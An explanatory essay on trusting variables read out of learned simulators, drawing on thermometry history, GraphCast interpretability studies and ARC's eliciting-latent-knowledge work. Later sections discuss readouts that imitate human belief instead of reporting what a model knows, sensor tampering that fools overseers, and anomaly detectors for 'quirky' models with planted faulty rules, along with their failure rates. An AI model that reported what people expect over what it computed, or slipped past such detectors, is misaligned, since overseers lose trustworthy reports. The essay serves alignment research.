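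Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has an interpretation that makes them all true. This holds even if they are all false about the vault. Logicians can construct such an interpretation from numbers, or even from the symbols in the sentences, and a large simulator also contains plenty of material for constructing one.

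More answers from the teacher would rule out some bad interpretations. For example, an interpretation that confused diamonds with eggs would probably fail on questions about frying. But if the teacher makes systematic mistakes, a wrong interpretation can fit the answers better than the right one, just as the human-imitating readout can. Sutter and colleagues found a similar weakness in swap tests, where a flexible enough alignment map can match almost any small causal model.

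Testers therefore have to limit which interpretations they accept, for example by requiring that the simulator use the variables as the words suggest. They could also follow a learned simulator through its training and record when a variable that tracks diamonds first appears. The variable may be easier to recognise then than in the finished simulator.

### Thermometers without known temperatures

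Scientists once had to choose between thermometers without knowing any true temperatures between the fixed points of their scales, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain why the problem seemed circular. A thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded. Its user needs a law to convert that expansion into a temperature, but would already have to know the temperatures to test the law.

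Thermometer makers could agree on 0°C for freezing water and 100°C for boiling water, but thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so he expected the mixture to be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol thermometer 33.7, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

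In 1847, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault published a test that did not need this assumption. He built several thermometers of one type, varied a detail that shouldn't matter, and checked whether they still agreed. He also compared air with another gas.

| What he compared | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|
| Mercury in different kinds of glass | 6.5°C, at about 350°C |
| Air at different densities | 0.3°C, at about 340°C |
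| Air and another gas | 2.95°C, at about 320°C |

The reasoning is the same as for the torn screen. One situation can't have two temperatures, so mercury thermometers that disagreed by 6.5°C couldn't all be right. Regnault could therefore reject mercury thermometers as a standard for high temperatures without knowing any of the true temperatures.

As Granados Mateo (2026) explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, he had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, though someone could always vary further details. This did not prove that air thermometers were correct. If air expanded unevenly with temperature, all his air thermometers might be wrong by the same amount. The test might also have been inconclusive, according to NYU's notes. Two types of thermometer could each have been consistent but disagreed with each other, or no type might have passed.

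Testers can apply Regnault's method to a readout by repeating the search from different starting points. In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", this would have revealed the problem with CCS, because different starting points led to different readouts. It would have been much less helpful in the experiment with the expert's opinion, where the probes mostly learned the opinion instead of splitting into two groups.

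Agreement between instruments can be more convincing when they work in different ways. In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood introduced a temperature scale for very hot objects based on how much pieces of clay shrank. His conversion put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. Methods using air, melting ice or the expansion of metals gave lower values, from 1,000°F to 2,233°F. According to NYU's notes, Chang considers each of these methods as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and sees their agreement as their main strength. The modern value is about 1,760°F, so the other methods correctly indicated that Wedgwood's figure was too high, though their own values differed by hundreds of degrees.

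Thermometry eventually gained a standard that did not depend on comparing instruments. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives off, whatever substance it contains. He and James Joule then measured how real gases differ from ideal ones, and used the results to correct the air thermometer. According to NYU's notes on this work, the air thermometer reads about 0.4°C too low at 300°C. If all air thermometers shared this error, Regnault could not have found it by comparing them with one another.

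## A worked case: variables found inside a weather model

GraphCast, a neural network from DeepMind, simulates the atmosphere using what it learned from past weather instead of equations written by physicists. It takes the global weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours from now. By feeding its predictions back in, it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the best operational single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 measures.

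Nothing in the weather model's state is labeled "hurricane". But meteorologists know where past hurricanes were and how their winds and pressures are related, so they can check whether a variable that seems to represent a hurricane really does. Researchers have tried several kinds of test on the same few variables.

### Looking inside GraphCast

GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis (a record of past weather made by combining a physical model with historical observations). An encoder maps the weather onto a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point. Sixteen successive layers update each point's numbers using those at connected points, and a decoder converts the result into wind, temperature, pressure and other variables.

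MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, searched the state after layer 8 with a sparse autoencoder, the method that breaks a network's activity into features. Theirs had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point. It approximates the 512 numbers at a point as:

state ≈ constant + Σ (activation of the feature) × (direction of the feature)

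A direction is a fixed list of 512 numbers, and the activation measures how strongly the feature is present. The autoencoder learned the directions from 40 years of weather without labels, so the researchers had to find out what, if anything, each feature stood for.

### A feature that follows cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette used a crowdsourced dataset that marks where tropical cyclones were in 2019–2021. For each feature, they fitted a simple probe that predicts from that feature alone whether a mesh point lies inside a cyclone. Only about one point in 10,000 does, so accuracy would mean little. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

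F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48. If its precision and recall were equal, about half the points it flagged would be in a cyclone, and it would flag about half of all cyclone points. The best single neuron scored 0.01, so GraphCast must spread this information over many neurons. On maps, the feature was active in every major ocean basin that has cyclones, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

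A good match could be luck when there are 4,096 features to choose from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, made this unlikely by training five new autoencoders on layer 8 and comparing their features with the recorded positions of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best feature in each autoencoder had a median F1 between 0.345 and 0.512.

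But the five searches produced different sets of features. In one, the best feature was far ahead of the next (0.512 against 0.203), while in another the gap was only 0.027. In one search, the feature that best matched the storms' positions wasn't the one that best matched their pressure patterns. So it is safer to treat "the cyclone feature" as part of one possible description of GraphCast's state than as a fixed component of GraphCast.

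Liu and colleagues also followed one feature through Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The feature was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 when the storm was intense, and faded before the storm ended. A readout that used this feature would probably miss many storms that are forming or dying out, and the feature's median score doesn't show this.

They also found an ambiguity about time. For each layer, they took the feature that best matched the storms' current positions and compared it with their positions six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, the feature typically matched the later positions better. This makes sense, since the layers are turning the present weather into a forecast. But a storm moving at 20 km/h covers 120 km in six hours, so testers have to say which moment they are asking about.

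The search worked less well for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, one of the autoencoders did no better than a single neuron, which scored 0.30. For blocking, in which a weather pattern stays in place and holds up others, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may still represent blocking in a way that no single feature captures.

### Sea ice that is neither input nor output

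Two other features rise and fall over the year with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast's inputs and outputs don't include the extent of the ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers it from the weather, because ice affects the air above it, but they claim only a correlation.

The correlation is weak evidence because many other things at the poles also follow the seasons. GraphCast takes incoming sunlight as an input, and a feature that tracked sunlight or cold air would produce a similar yearly curve. A better test would compare the same date in different years. If the Arctic feature stands for ice, it should be weaker in a September with unusually little ice than in one with a lot, even when the air temperature is the same. MacMillan and Ouellette don't report such a test, and they didn't change these features to see how the forecast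 would respond.

The researchers repeated the search on a GraphCast with random, untrained weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data contain them, so a yearly cycle alone doesn't show that GraphCast has learned anything about ice. The most active features of the trained model looked more like weather, while those of the untrained one mainly marked fixed regions of the globe. The researchers made this comparison by eye and reported no cyclone score for the untrained model.

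### Making a hurricane stronger

To find out whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's activation by a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the state unchanged. Larger multipliers gave stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre. At every setting below 1.5, the storm kept roughly to its path and died out over land. At 1.5 it grew without limit, which no real storm could do. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports comparable control over another AI weather model, in which changing single features shifted temperature forecasts by up to 3 K.

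This is good evidence that the forecast depends on the cyclone feature, but it doesn't show that the feature represents a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that a feature might be active around hurricanes merely because it detects strongly rotating air, and increasing the rotation would also strengthen a hurricane.

They therefore checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. In a cyclone, the pull of the low pressure at the centre approximately balances the forces that push the circling air outwards:

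*g* × d*Z*/d*r* = *v*²/*r* + *f* × *v*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *r* is the distance from the centre, *v* is the speed of the air around the centre, and *f* depends on the latitude. *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, which dips towards the centre. Suppose the wind is 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre, and *f* is 0.00007 per second. The surface must slope by about 5.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind rises by 20%, to 60 m/s, the slope must rise by 42%, to about 7.8 metres per kilometre. Multiplying wind and pressure by the same amount would therefore break the balance.

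At moderate settings, the altered storms kept this balance closely. They also largely satisfied conservation of mass and the balance between air pressure and the weight of the air above. But MacMillan and Ouellette note that GraphCast may have repaired the storm after their change. It could have done so in the eight layers after the one they altered, or in any later step of the forecast. Othello-GPT's later layers similarly restored part of the old board after an edit. If GraphCast can turn any push towards a stronger storm into a balanced storm, the check tests GraphCast more than the feature. Scaling other features that are active in storms would help to show whether it can.

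### A useful feature with no meaning

MacMillan and Ouellette noticed features whose average activity followed the structure of GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. The mesh is made by dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid into smaller triangles six times, and the points from the early rounds have more and longer connections.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, devised a test for such features. They shift all the weather in the input east or west by a fixed angle and run GraphCast again. A feature that represents weather should move with it, whereas a mesh-locked feature should stay where it was. For each feature they calculate:

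*s* = (correlation with the original pattern left in place) − (correlation with the original pattern shifted along with the weather)

A feature perfectly locked to the mesh would have an *s* of about 1, while one that follows the weather perfectly would have an *s* of about −1 if its shifted pattern is unrelated to the original. Gu and Last called a feature mesh-locked if *s* was at least 0.5 for all five angles they tried, and six features met this standard.

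They then set one of these features to zero throughout a 48-hour forecast, starting from six different dates in 2020. The error in the forecast height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), a standard measure, rose by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing an unlocked feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Some mesh-locked features mattered less, and those that covered smaller areas tended to have smaller effects.

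In the vault example, the counter of display-case openings carried information that nothing used. GraphCast, by contrast, depends on this feature, even though the feature corresponds to no known weather quantity. Ranking variables by how much removing each one increases the global error would place it above a feature linked to rotating air, whose removal mattered mainly near storms. A large effect on the forecast is therefore a poor guide to what a feature represents.

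### Weakening and strengthening seven storms

Gu and Last also studied one feature linked to convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and another linked to vorticity, the rotation of air near the surface. Both processes help cyclones intensify. The names come from the weather usually found where each feature is active, and Gu and Last stress that this doesn't prove the features represent those processes.

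They changed each feature near seven storms that intensified rapidly, using this rule:

new activation = activation + (α − 1) × (activation above its normal level)

The normal level comes from storm-free days at the same place and time of year. If the activation is 10 and the normal level is 2, setting α to 0 lowers the activation to 2, and setting α to 2 raises it to 18.

With α at 0, the storms deepened less, meaning the pressure at their centres fell less. The median reduction in deepening was 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. It was less than 0.1 hPa for control features that are active about as often worldwide. But inside the storms, the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features. Suppressing a barely active feature can't do much, so features that are active in storms for other reasons would have been a stricter test.

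Doubling groups of convection or vorticity features in a forecast of Ida also raised the activity of MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature, by up to 65%. This supports the view that the feature represents the simulated storm, because such a feature should respond when other changes strengthen the storm. It also shows that features with other labels can strengthen a storm, so the strengthening in the earlier scaling experiment isn't enough to identify the cyclone feature.

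GraphCast usually predicts that rapidly intensifying storms will be weaker than they turn out to be, and Gu and Last tried to correct this by raising α. With the best setting for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. But the best setting differed widely between storms, as these errors in hPa show:

| α for the convection feature | Ida | Haishen | Haiyan |
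|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 8.87 | 4.87 | 1.81 |
| 1.5 | 7.43 | 2.37 | 1.67 |
| 2.5 | 2.59 | 12.88 | 7.54 |

A forecaster can't choose α by looking at what the storm later did, so Gu and Last also chose it for each storm using only the other six. The median error was then 7.43 hPa, worse than the unchanged forecast's 6.40 hPa. The 51% improvement therefore depended on choosing α with hindsight.

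The vorticity feature did much better. The best setting for the other six storms was always 3, and using it cut the median error from about 6.5 to 2.5 hPa. A simple statistical correction, adding the other six storms' average error to the forecast, cut it to 2.3 hPa without changing GraphCast's internal state.

Even the successful correction is weak evidence of what the vorticity feature means. GraphCast made all seven storms too weak, so almost anything that strengthened them by a suitable amount would have reduced the error. Suppressing the features is more informative, because it shows that the predicted storms depend on them.

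### When the yardstick is wrong

Gu and Last measured these errors against ERA5, which understates how deep the storms were because its grid is too coarse to capture the centre of an intense cyclone. Its minimum pressures for the seven storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. This gap is several times larger than the errors Gu and Last were trying to correct.

Suppose a storm's central pressure falls to 900 hPa, but ERA5 gives 942 and GraphCast predicts 949. Adjusting a feature until the forecast reaches 942 removes all of the error measured against ERA5 but only 14% of the true error, which falls from 49 to 42 hPa. Forecasts that overshot ERA5, as some for Haishen did, may even have been closer to the real pressure.

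GraphCast also learned from ERA5, so its simulated storms are too shallow for the same reason. A test against ERA5 would not reveal this fault. Testers who care about real storms need measurements from outside ERA5, which Gu and Last recommend using in future work. Liu and colleagues already compared their features with a separate record of observed storm positions, but they took pressure from ERA5.

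Better data at the end of training may not be enough to remove the bias. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined two newer AI models trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more detailed operational data. The storms these models simulated were still close in strength to those in ERA5.

### Reading the forecast before it is finished

Researchers can read quantities that GraphCast outputs, such as wind and pressure, from its internal state without searching for features. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) pass the state after an early layer to GraphCast's own decoder, skipping the later layers. Because the same information can take a different form in each layer, they first apply a translator, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant. They fit one translator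 per layer to bring its output as close as possible to the state after the last layer.

The method showed that GraphCast begins forecasting early. Even with all sixteen layers skipped, its error for most variables was only 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather won't change. The early layers then added broad changes, and the later ones added finer detail. Large weather systems had a realistic balance of wind and pressure from the start, while smaller ones became more balanced with each layer. Beylich and colleagues found a similar pattern in two AI weather models with different designs.

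The decoder gives each output a fixed meaning, so people don't have to guess what a direction stands for. But the method can't find sea ice, because the decoder has no output for it. A translator is a fitted map, so it could supply some of the forecast itself. Beylich and colleagues limit this risk by using the same simple translator everywhere on the globe. They acknowledge that the method would fail if early layers held information that no such map could convert. They also read the state without changing it, so their results don't show which parts of an early layer the later ones use.

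Work that is more exploratory has to rely on visual judgement. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, found patterns in GraphCast's state that resembled maps of humidity and large atmospheric waves. Some numbers contributed to both patterns. The researchers present the matches as ideas for further tests.

### Storms stronger than any in training

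A readout is most valuable in rare, dangerous weather, where the simulator may fail. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested for such failures in another AI weather model, FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another without strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 to 5. They used both to forecast 20 storms in Category 5, the strongest class.

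The version trained without strong cyclones predicted much weaker storms. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its scores for ordinary weather were about the same as those of the full version, so nobody could have detected the problem from those scores. When the training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean, FourCastNet could partly make up for this with what it had learned from other oceans.

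A perfect readout attached to the restricted version would correctly show that the simulated storm was moderate, even though the real one was devastating. Checking the balance of wind and pressure wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Neither version kept that balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, and the one that forecast strong storms well was no better. A physical check can therefore fail to distinguish a simulator that predicts such storms from one that can't.

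GraphCast has a similar weakness with record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with ECMWF's physics-based forecast for 2018 and 2020. GraphCast and the other AI models underestimated heat records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

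Newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts do better. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that they outperform leading physics-based systems for most variables, even beyond local records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports typical errors for record heat of 1.4–2.9 K for the AI models and 2.8–4.1 K for the physics-based system. Chalumeau and colleagues found that one new model, FGN, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they compared, but still made the strongest winds too weak. AI models can therefore forecast unprecedented weather, but a readout of a cyclone's strength would still inherit the simulator's bias.

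### The missing swap test

The table shows which tests the studies of GraphCast's features report.

| Test | Cyclone feature | Sea-ice features | Mesh-locked feature | Convection and vorticity features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known quantity | F1 of 0.48; similar features in five more searches | Similar yearly cycle only | None found | Statistical association |
| Same search on an untrained model | No score | Compared by eye | None | None |
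| Change the feature and continue the forecast | Storms respond as expected | None | Error rises by 19% | Storms respond as expected |
| Compare with control features | None | None | Much larger effect than the control | Much larger effect, but the controls were nearly silent in storms |
| Swap in a value from another forecast | None | None | None | None |
| Storms beyond the training range | None | None | None | None |

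A swap would be a stronger test of the cyclone feature than scaling, because GraphCast would have produced the new value. Testers could copy the feature's activity around a mature hurricane into a forecast of the same storm two days earlier, at the storm's position on that day. Before running the test, they should predict that the pressure will fall, the winds will rise by an amount that matches the pressure drop, and the storm will keep roughly to its path.

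To rule out a feature that detects any strong rotation, they could repeat the swap with a deep mid-latitude storm as the source. Sun and colleagues explain that such storms can have equally low pressure but draw their energy from a different process. If the feature represents tropical cyclones, it should be nearly inactive in the mid-latitude storm, and copying its value into the hurricane should weaken the hurricane. If it responds to any strong rotation, the hurricane should stay strong.

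Even the right feature might have only a small effect, because GraphCast spreads information about a cyclone over several features. Testers should therefore compare its effect with that of swapping the whole state around the storm.

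## Deciding whether to rely on the readout where nobody can check

Suppose GraphCast's cyclone feature passed the swap test and every other test. A forecaster who used it to judge a storm stronger than any on record would still be assuming that it works for such storms. A rival readout might pass the same tests, so the forecaster needs another reason to trust the feature in that case.

### Penalties meant to favour the direct translator

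If two readouts match all the labels, a search could choose between them by looking at how they work. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the search's score:

total = errors on labelled cases + penalty

The direct translator and the human-imitating readout make equally few errors on correctly labelled cases, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty. All the penalties tried seem at first to favour the direct translator, but each could favour the human-imitating readout for some possible simulator.

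One penalty is on the readout's complexity. A readout that imitates a human has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how everything in it is related, while the direct translator only has to specify how each concept appears in the simulator. The direct translator's advantage should be greatest if we search for a readout that answers a single question, because the translator then needs only a few concepts.

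A penalty on length can select the wrong readout. The length of the human-imitating readout depends only on the person's model, while the translation gets longer as the simulator moves away from human concepts. Suppose the human-imitating readout takes 10 million bits to write down. If the simulator represents solid objects, the translation might take only 10,000 bits. If it represents the fields of fundamental physics, the translation might take 50 million, and the penalty would select the human-imitating readout instead. Christiano and colleagues don't think the physics example is realistic, but they note that existing neural networks already look complicated enough to need a long translation.

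Another penalty is on computation time. To imitate a person, a readout has to process all the evidence even for one simple question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the simulator has already computed. This advantage could last as simulators grow, because a larger simulator computes more in advance. But in a simulator with 10^13 variables, even a lookup might be slow.

The human-imitating readout needs to do difficult reasoning only if the labelled cases require it. A person couldn't decode an encrypted message, but the simulator might not be able to either, and then the direct translator would have no advantage. Developers would need cases that take a person a lot of work but that the simulator has already solved, and reading the simulator's solution would have to take less computation than any other way to get the answer. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such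 a dataset exists, and they found this idea more promising than a penalty on complexity.

The next penalty applies to readouts that use variables the simulator computes late. It counts the computation needed to produce those variables, plus the readout's own computation. The direct translator can answer a question about noon once the simulation reaches noon, but the human-imitating readout has to wait for the rest of the footage because a clue might appear later.

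In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. He will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Right after the tampering, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, though he may still steal it or leave it. A readout could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps on the labelled cases, the penalty favours it.

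Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising readouts that work with many different simulators. The penalty would target readouts that imitate a person, since these need only the footage, while a translation fits only one simulator. But an imitating readout could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the simulator it expects, and returning nonsense if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the simulator has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

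These counterexamples show that none of the penalties guarantees the right readout, but not that the penalties usually fail. They are most convincing when the translation is short enough for people to read, as with a program that counts gliders. With a long translation, users couldn't tell which readout the penalty had favoured unless they knew how long the correct translation should be.

### Concepts that any good model would share

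People would have more reason to expect a translation if some concepts had to appear in every good model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this is certain. They consider two models, each with its own latent variable, and two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Three conditions matter:

- **Agreement:** both models give the same probabilities for *X*₁ and *X*₂.
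- **Mediation:** in each model, the latent variable accounts for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. For anyone who knows its value, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out the first model's latent variable, and so is *X*₂ alone.

A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, given agreement and mediation, the first model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if the first model's variable is a natural latent.

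The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. Once the gas has settled, measuring either of two separate portions gives the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion reveals almost nothing more about the other. Any model that explains what the two portions have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

Redundancy is necessary because the second model might use *X*₁ itself as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing more from it. The first model's variable must then be a function of *X*₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, a function of *X*₂ alone.

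The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it 1,000 times more. Knowing the second batch's results leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, most of it from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

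Some questions people care about probably come close to meeting the conditions. For example, a mature cyclone affects the wind on both sides of its eye, so people can detect it from either side. A question about a vanished friend's happiness is unlikely to meet them, because that happiness may leave no trace people can observe.

The diamond is a harder case. Normally the camera and the scale both reveal whether it is there, but a theft that fools the camera breaks this redundancy. Suppose the diamond is missing in one in 1,000 cases where the picture shows it. The picture then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, less than in the coin example. But the second model's latent variable could be the picture itself, and a translation based on it would miss every theft that fools the camera. The theorem allows this because it limits only the average uncertainty, and the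 thefts the owner cares about are rare.

Choosing other parts of the vault as *X*₁ and *X*₂ might restore the redundancy, but then agreement could fail. If a robber uses a trick that only the simulator can foresee, people will expect a diamond where the simulator predicts an empty pedestal. People want to use the simulator partly because its predictions are better than theirs.

A natural latent doesn't exist for every pair of observables, and even when one exists, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell note that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Testers can at least check whether two separate regions of the simulated world each reveal the located variable. If they do, a model with different internals probably contains the variable too, but it could still be the wrong one for the question.

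### Answers that arise in the usual way

Another possible assumption is that an answer is safe to accept if it arises in the same way as the answers people have checked. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a procedure based on this idea:

1. Collect cases in which the picture shows a diamond because the diamond is there.
2. Find an explanation of how the simulator's computations produce that picture.
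3. In a new case with the same picture, test whether the explanation still applies.
4. Accept the picture as evidence of a safe diamond only if it does.

Normally, the picture stays the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the robber chose a stone that looks the same. This procedure checks for an unusual reason behind the output, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector checks for unusual inputs. Nobody has to understand the trick in advance or locate a variable for the diamond.

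In practice, several mechanisms will contribute to the picture, and the checked data may include a few cases of tampering. People therefore set a limit ε that they believe exceeds the share of cases due to bad mechanisms. They call a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases. A new case passes only if every plausibly good set explains it.

For example, suppose that among cases where the picture shows a diamond, nobody tried to steal it in 95%, a guard stopped a thief in 4.9%, and tampering produced the picture in 0.1%. The table shows how the limit affects new cases.

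| Limit ε | Mechanisms that a plausibly good set can leave out | A guard stops a thief | Someone tampers with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | Passes | Passes (missed) |
| 0.2% | Tampering | Passes | Fails |
| 6% | Tampering, the guard or both | Fails (false alarm) | Fails |

The middle setting works, but people could choose it only if they had a good estimate of how much tampering was in the data.

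A new kind of defence causes more trouble. If the vault stops a thief with a mechanism that never appeared in the checked cases, the case fails at every setting, just as it would with a new kind of tampering. At worst, the procedure would reject any solution that people hadn't already seen, including good ones.

ARC suggests a possible repair that uses a camera as well as a pressure plate under the diamond. It would check whether the usual common cause, the diamond being safe, explains why the two readings agree. That is still the explanation when a new defence protects the diamond, but not when a robber takes the diamond and fakes both readings. Whether this works depends on what counts as an explanation, which ARC had not settled when it made the suggestion.

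### What detectors have achieved

Johnston and colleagues built a simpler version of this procedure for "quirky" language models, which follow a faulty rule when certain names appear. Their detectors only flag internal activity that differs from the activity on trusted questions, without explaining it.

The best detector trained only on trusted questions had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. When detectors could also train on the test questions, without labels showing which were anomalous, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. The first setting resembles a case where people have to catch a failure the first time it happens. In the second, they can collect suspicious examples and improve the detector.

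Different detectors usually succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The scores of two common types had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so using both would add little protection.

The detectors also flagged many correct answers. The best Llama detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer and 0.77 where it didn't. A detector of unusual mechanisms should flag these cases, but this means it will reject some correct answers.

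A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 must either raise many false alarms or miss many anomalies. If the scores for normal and anomalous cases are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector that flags 1% of normal cases catches only about 20% of anomalies. To catch 99% of anomalies, it would have to flag about 80% of normal cases. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, a detector that flags 1% of normal cases would miss half the anomalies. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

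According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has yet turned the full procedure into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on explaining why neural networks perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) argues that a good explanation could predict when a model's accuracy will fail in new circumstances, which is what users of a readout need to know. But he thinks such explanations are less likely than not to be practical to find, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

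### When no quick test separates two mechanisms

Even someone who understood both mechanisms might have no efficient way to tell which one was operating in a particular case. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*^*n* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of *a*.

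The number 561 passes Fermat's primality test for every choice of *a*, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, are so rare that they hardly matter when testing random numbers. They matter much more when someone searches for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. In the same way, a search for plans that produce good footage can favour tampering.

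Mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found quick tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Christiano knows of no clear example of two different mechanisms that no efficient test can separate. He still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

If no efficient test could recognise tampering, the penalties wouldn't help either, because there would be no practical honest readout for the search to find. People would then have to make tampering harder than protecting the diamond, for example by installing many independent sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses in them.

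### A readout that may decline to answer

A readout can avoid some errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, developers could keep every readout that matches the labels and give an answer only when all of them agree. If a theft leaves the footage unchanged, the direct translator and the human-imitating readout disagree, so the combined readout answers "don't know".

The combined readout abstains when the readouts it combines disagree, so how cautious it is depends on which ones the developers keep. If they keep every function that matches the labels, some of those functions will disagree on any new case, and the combined readout will never answer one. If they keep only the plausible functions, they are assuming that the right readout is among them.

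There is also an argument that no abstaining readout can come with a strong guarantee. Suppose a method for finding readouts starts from any set of correctly labelled cases and makes two promises:

- When the readout answers "yes", the true answer is always "yes".
- The readout answers "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set.

Because the new "yes" answers are certain to be right, developers can add them to the labelled set and run the method again, with a different simulator if necessary. The next readout covers slightly more cases, and its answers become labels too. If every round succeeds, it seems the process could continue until the readout covers every case, however strange.

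This is suspicious because the right answer in a strange case can depend on why people ask the question. If an operation turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would look healthy, but it couldn't digest ordinary food and would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Labels from ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show that mirror-imaging matters for one and not the other. A method that got both cases right would seem to have learned what people value from labels that contain no information about it. If this argument is right, no method can keep both promises when it starts from a limited set of easy cases.

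This argument is not a proof, and several replies weaken it. One is that a method can keep improving forever without reaching every case. Suppose the labelled cases are nights with up to 100 visitors to the vault, and each round adds nights with one more visitor. The readout improves in every round but never covers a night when someone attacks the camera's transistors. To avoid this, the method would have to guarantee that each round covers some share of the remaining cases, rather than just one more.

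A realistic guarantee would also leave some chance of error. If each round independently has a 1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of adding none in 100 rounds is only 37%. Developers could require several readouts to agree before adding a label, but this helps much less if the readouts make the same errors.

Another reply is that repetition can't create information. If the original labels, the simulator and some assumptions about concepts already determine the answer in a distant case, a good enough method could find it in one step, and repeating smaller steps is just a slower way to calculate it. If they don't determine the answer, at least one round must fail to meet its guarantee. The disagreement is therefore about how much the original labels determine.

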